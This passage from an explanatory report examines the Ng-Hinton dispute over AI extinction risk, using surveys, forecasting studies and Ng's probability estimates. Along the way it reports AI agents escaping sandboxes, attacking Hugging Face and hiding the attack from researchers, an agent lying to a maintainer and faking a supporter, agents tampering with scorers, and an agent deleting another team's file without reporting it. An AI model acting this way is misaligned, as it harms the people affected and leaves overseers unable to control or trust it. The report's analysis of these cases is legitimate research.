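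Ng held to his view in September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation. In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) traces that wave of warnings to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The Next Web, which published the article, had examined the posts that followed and found people imitating one another rather than a coordinated campaign.

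### On stage together in August 2026

Hinton and Ng shared a stage with the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. Buntz (2026) reports the discussion in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge regarding AI*. Hinton pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies train and test them. He said the systems were "doing things people did not intend them to do". He also described a computer worm from University of Toronto research. It uses LLMs to look for new security flaws as it spreads, whereas an ordinary worm exploits the same flaw everywhere.

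The best-known escape had happened in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task was to exploit a software flaw. Hinton says they worked out how to collaborate and then hid what they had done from the researchers. Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) write in *Think people hate AI now?* that investigators found the agents had acted as a "collective". The attack counts against Ng's comparison with motors, because these agents did harm before anyone had put them into a product.

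Ng accepted that AI creates security risks. He said that training on the public internet makes a model potentially good at many things, from school exams to cyberattacks. But he rejected the idea that generative AI is turning into "a separate species" capable of taking over the world. Hinton was warning at the time of "new kinds of beings" whose goals could become harder to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026).

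They also disagreed about what AI companies want. Ng said leading laboratories spread fear to get laws passed against open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hinton said all industries would prefer to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did. Both could be right, since a company may lobby for rules that burden its rivals while opposing those that burden itself.

### The steps Ng rejects

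Ng argues that AI will not surpass people, at least for a long time. At Ai4 he said that people have "a massive amount of context that AI does not have", gained from decades of conversation and experience and from knowing their own businesses. He saw no plausible way for AI to close that gap "for many decades". As evidence, he said that when people ask AI to brainstorm, it may offer one or two decent ideas along with several ridiculous ones.

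That is weak support for a forecast of many decades. AI systems lack much of the context Ng describes because nobody has given it to them, and companies can give an agent access to their records and conversations. Context also matters less in some fields, as AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 show. Ng made the claim while talking about work and education, where he wanted to encourage young people, and not as a reply to Hinton on extinction. An AI could know less about a company than its manager does and still be better at breaking into the company's computers.

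The other steps he rejects appear in his Senate statement, which estimates the chance of an AI takeover causing extinction within 100 years:

| What would have to happen | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1 in 100 |

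Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said a more rigorous study would do better. If the risk is constant over the century, Hinton's 20-year estimate is about ten million times Ng's for the same period.

Ng's low estimate of the chance that AI will turn on humanity rests partly on an experiment. He gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and added that people were the biggest cause of them. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that today's models know they should obey the law and avoid harm.

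Hinton has used the same example and largely agrees with Ng about it. In September 2026 he said that a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realise that this was not what anyone meant. His separate argument about subgoals concerns what an AI does to complete a task, even one it has understood correctly. Ng's experiment did not test that, but the Hugging Face attack did. The attack counts against Ng's view that models can be relied on to obey the law, though breaking into a company's computers is very far from trying to kill everyone.

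Ng thinks other AI systems would very likely catch a rogue one. Hinton hopes for something similar but regards it as an unsolved research problem. He wants international institutes to study how to make the most powerful systems benevolent, so that they can restrain malevolent ones, "because we won't be able to". The agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence for Hinton's view, since they cooperated with one another instead of raising the alarm.

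Ng allows that an AI might manipulate people into using nuclear weapons, but he expects the safeguards around such weapons to hold. There is some evidence that AI agents will manipulate people. Field describes a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public project, lied to the project's maintainer, and created a second agent to pose as a user who supported the change. But fooling a volunteer programmer is much easier than fooling the people who guard nuclear weapons, and killing everyone on Earth would be harder still. Ng's doubts are strongest about these harder steps, which Hinton describes in the least detail.

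Ng's multiplication also depends on whether AI will surpass people. He has to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and an AI clever enough to evade other systems would probably be better at getting weapons too. If Hinton is right about how intelligent AI will become, all three chances rise together. They would still have to rise a long way, to about 58% each, for their product to reach 20%.

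## Would agreement about understanding settle the dispute over risk?

Agreement that LLMs understand the world would probably not settle the dispute over extinction risk. Ng and Hinton already agree that they do, yet still disagree sharply about the risk. Other researchers would come to agree about the risk only if they also thought that understanding makes AI dangerous. Many don't think so, and Gary Marcus fears AI partly because he believes it understands too little.

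### Sorting researchers by two questions

People's views on whether LLMs understand do not always predict their views on risk. If they did, those who think LLMs understand would be worried and everyone else would be calm. Hinton and Bender fit that pattern, and LeCun roughly does, but Ng and Marcus do not.

| Researcher | Do LLMs understand the world? | Is extinction a serious risk? | Other dangers they stress |
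|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| Ng | To some extent | No | Bias, job losses, concentration of power |
| Marcus | No | Slight | Misuse, reckless people with poorly controlled AI |
| LeCun | Very superficially | No | Unreliable or toxic products |
| Bender | No | No, a distraction | Discrimination, surveillance, data theft, exploited workers |

Marcus is the hardest to classify because his views on catastrophe and extinction differ. In May 2023, he wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton agreed that AI posed a serious risk. A month later, in an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2023), he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now". He was worried that people were building systems they could not control very well.

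Marcus has since become a little more worried about extinction. He had thought it vanishingly unlikely, but in July 2025, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate to about 3%. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction by this and others include the collapse of civilisation.) The change followed the launch of Elon Musk's Grok 4, which kept producing antisemitic and violent text. Marcus imagined a powerful, reckless person spreading an AI that was "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)".

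His 3% is less than a third of Hinton's lower figure of 10%, but 300,000 times Ng's hypothetical 1 in 10 million. In September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea that AI might end humanity within five years. He wrote that nobody had convincingly explained how a superintelligent AI with a motive would manage to kill everyone, a complaint close to Ng's in 2023. But he expects AI to cause deaths, and he told Fox Business in October that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

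In his 2023 conversation with Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the models' understanding of the world "extremely superficial" because they learn almost entirely from text. Yet he had no doubt that AI would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. He thought an AI takeover unrealistic because the AI would need a motive to dominate. People have that motive because they are a social species, he argued, and designers need not give it to machines.

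LeCun could still make that argument if he came to think that LLMs understand the world well, but he might have to give up another. He said it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had a blueprint for it, and he compared the attempt to designing seatbelts before there are cars. If he decided that LLMs were the blueprint, he would have to drop that objection. He and Hinton would still disagree about whether AI will seek control as a subgoal, which is much the same disagreement that Ng and Hinton have.

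Bender's position on risk does not depend on whether language models understand the world. The harms she lists, which Ng quoted in *Existential Risk?*, include surveillance and "pollution of the information ecosystem". A model that understands nothing can still contribute to both, so she would have no reason to worry less about them if she decided that models do understand.

Five well-known people could be unusual, but a survey points the same way. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 327 recently published researchers. Of these, 51% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, and 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Even if everyone in the 36% also believed that models could understand, about 15% of the group must have accepted understanding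 but rejected the claim about catastrophe, as Ng does.

More surprisingly, only 37% of women thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men, but 46% of women found the catastrophe plausible, well above the overall figure. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minorities may trust society less to manage dangerous technology because AI already harms them disproportionately. Doubt about understanding and fear of catastrophe can therefore be common in the same group, though group averages can't show whether the same women held both views.

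### When an answer would narrow the gap

A calculation with invented numbers shows when understanding is a crux. Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance of extinction at 20% if LLMs understand the world and 10% if they don't, and is 90% sure that they do. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10%, or 19%. A doubter puts the chance at 1% if they understand and 0.5% if they don't, and is only 20% sure that they do. His overall estimate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 0.6%.

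These two disagree strongly about understanding, and their estimates of extinction risk differ by 18.4 percentage points. If both learned for certain that LLMs understand, her estimate would rise to 20% and his to 1%. They would then agree about understanding, but their risk estimates would be slightly further apart, at 19 points.

The result changes if the doubter thinks that understanding would make AI dangerous. Suppose he puts the risk at 15% if LLMs understand, and keeps his other numbers. His overall estimate is then 3.4%. If he learns that LLMs do understand, it rises to 15%, within 5 points of hers.

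| Doubter's estimate of the risk if LLMs understand | Gap at the start | Gap if both learn that LLMs understand | Gap if both learn that they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.4 points | 19 points | 9.5 points |
| 15% | 15.6 points | 5 points | 9.5 points |

So settling a disagreement about understanding brings two people closer on risk only if they draw similar conclusions from the answer. As the last column shows, the gap could also narrow if the worried researcher learned that LLMs don't understand and lowered her estimate, but the experiments on world models suggest that they do. Ng is like the doubter who puts the risk at 1% after learning that LLMs understand.

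### Could agreement be necessary without being enough?

Hinton's stronger remark, that researchers can't reach a consensus on the dangers while they differ about understanding, is defensible. Someone who thinks that LLMs only rearrange text will reject his argument about subgoals and persuasion from the start, and may never ask whether safeguards would work. Ng does ask, which is why he and Hinton can argue about goals and weapons. On this view, agreement about understanding makes it possible to debate the risks but doesn't settle that debate.

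Marcus and Hinton are evidence that people can agree on much of what to do about AI's dangers without agreeing on whether language models understand. In spring 2023 Marcus called for a neutral, non-profit international agency to work on making AI safe. After Hinton left Google and urged scientists to collaborate on ways of controlling the technology, Marcus wrote that Hinton had independently arrived at "a very similar place". But they didn't agree on the chance of extinction, so their example is stronger evidence about AI's dangers in general than about extinction.

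His reasoning also runs in the opposite direction, because he sees a lack of understanding as part of the danger. In 2025 he doubted that training alone could make AI safe unless the systems could represent moral principles and reason about them. If he became convinced that LLMs understand morality, he might worry less about accidents. Hinton worries more about systems that understand people well enough to manipulate them.

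Another, more general reply to Hinton is that a system's danger depends on what it can do and what it is trying to do, whatever anyone calls the process inside it. A chess player facing a strong chess program can expect to lose without first deciding whether it understands chess. Similarly, Bender could keep calling LLMs parrots and still accept that they can break into computers. The parrot view makes such abilities seem unlikely, but it doesn't rule them out, and a demonstration can establish them.

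### What divides the experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for questions whose answers might change their minds about the risk. All the worried participants were experts in the field, while nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting. Over eight weeks of reading, debating and making forecasts, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

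In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group and the sceptics hardly changed their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason the estimates changed so little.

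The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer could be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%.

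The institute found four larger sources of disagreement:

- how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond

The four larger disagreements are very close to the points on which Ng and Hinton differ, but whether LLMs understand the world is not among them. Its absence from the questions for 2030 would mean little, because no event will settle it by then, but the larger disagreements had no such deadline. The study was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show what divides the whole field. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

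Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked how much they agreed with nine statements based on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews. None of the nine statements was about whether AI understands anything. The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can always turn off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

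One of Field's expert respondents held a view much like the one that separates Ng from Hinton, writing that LLMs have "a broad understanding" but "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The expert accepted that LLMs understand, within limits, but not that they have the goals that would make this understanding dangerous.

Field also found that 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence," the term for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals. Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Learning about the idea may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. Reading a short passage on AI barely changed participants' opinions, whichever passage Field gave them. Only about 10% of the people he invited took part, and those already interested in the subject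 may have been more willing to answer.

### How much understanding, and how soon?

Asking how much LLMs understand might work better than asking whether they do. Ng's "to some extent" and LeCun's "extremely superficial" may not differ much. The danger depends more on how much LLMs understand and how soon they will match people.

The best example of this is Yoshua Bengio's change of mind, which he described in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and followed the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He cut his forecast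 for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the letter calling for a pause.

Bengio changed his view of the danger after reassessing what the models could do, much as Ng and Hinton hoped other researchers might. But he didn't need to decide whether the models truly understood. He wrote that ChatGPT could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning", which was enough to alarm him.

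Field's survey also suggests that timing matters. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Of the experts he surveyed, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about. Academics' average agreement was 3.18 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while safety researchers' was 1.86. The safety researchers were also more willing to believe that existing methods could produce AGI. However, there were only about ten of them, and the survey came before AI's mathematical proofs of 2026, which make "too far away" much harder to defend.

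The Forecasting Research Institute's results show that agreement about when AI will become very capable would not necessarily settle the dispute over risk. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100. Yet when asked when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

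Timing probably explains only part of the gap between Ng and Hinton, too. Hinton expects AI to surpass people much sooner than Ng does. But Ng's low estimate of the risk covered a century, which allows time for AI to catch up, so he must also have relied on his confidence in AI's goals and in human safeguards.

### Bengio's psychological explanation

Bengio thinks some of the disagreement has little to do with evidence. He writes that most people want to believe their work does good, so a researcher who has spent decades on AI will find it painful to think that AI could be disastrous. That researcher may look for reassuring arguments and stop there. Bengio says he looked away from the danger himself. He also warns that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can affect worried researchers too, including him.

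If he is right, an agreed answer about understanding would change people's views on risk less than Ng and Hinton expected, because a researcher with a strong motive to doubt the danger could accept the answer and find another reason for doubt. But this explanation can't cover everyone. Hinton had devoted as much of his career to AI as Ng had, and became worried anyway. Most of the sceptics in the forecasting study were superforecasters rather than AI experts, so they had no life's work in AI to defend. People who are worried about AI may also have motives. A reader who commented on the institute's post pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history.

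### Measuring what AI does

The sceptics in the forecasting study gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Researchers can look for such behaviour without agreeing on whether the AI understands what it is doing.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, did this in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes another kind, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

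OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A general conclusion that LLMs do or don't understand the world would apply to all of these models, so it couldn't explain why one cheated almost 80 times as often as another.

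Understanding does matter for interpreting a particular case. The agent that deleted the file may not have grasped that another team needed it, or it may have known and deleted it anyway. Better information might fix a failure to grasp the need, while knowingly deleting the file would be closer to what Hinton fears. But this is a narrow question about what one system represented at one moment, and researchers can investigate it by changing the information the agent has and rerunning the task.

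How often an AI cheats on office work is weak evidence of whether it would seek control or cause human extinction. The test is still relevant to the dispute, because small offences can be a sign of larger ones. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also describes July's attack on Hugging Face as cheating, because the OpenAI agents broke in while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.
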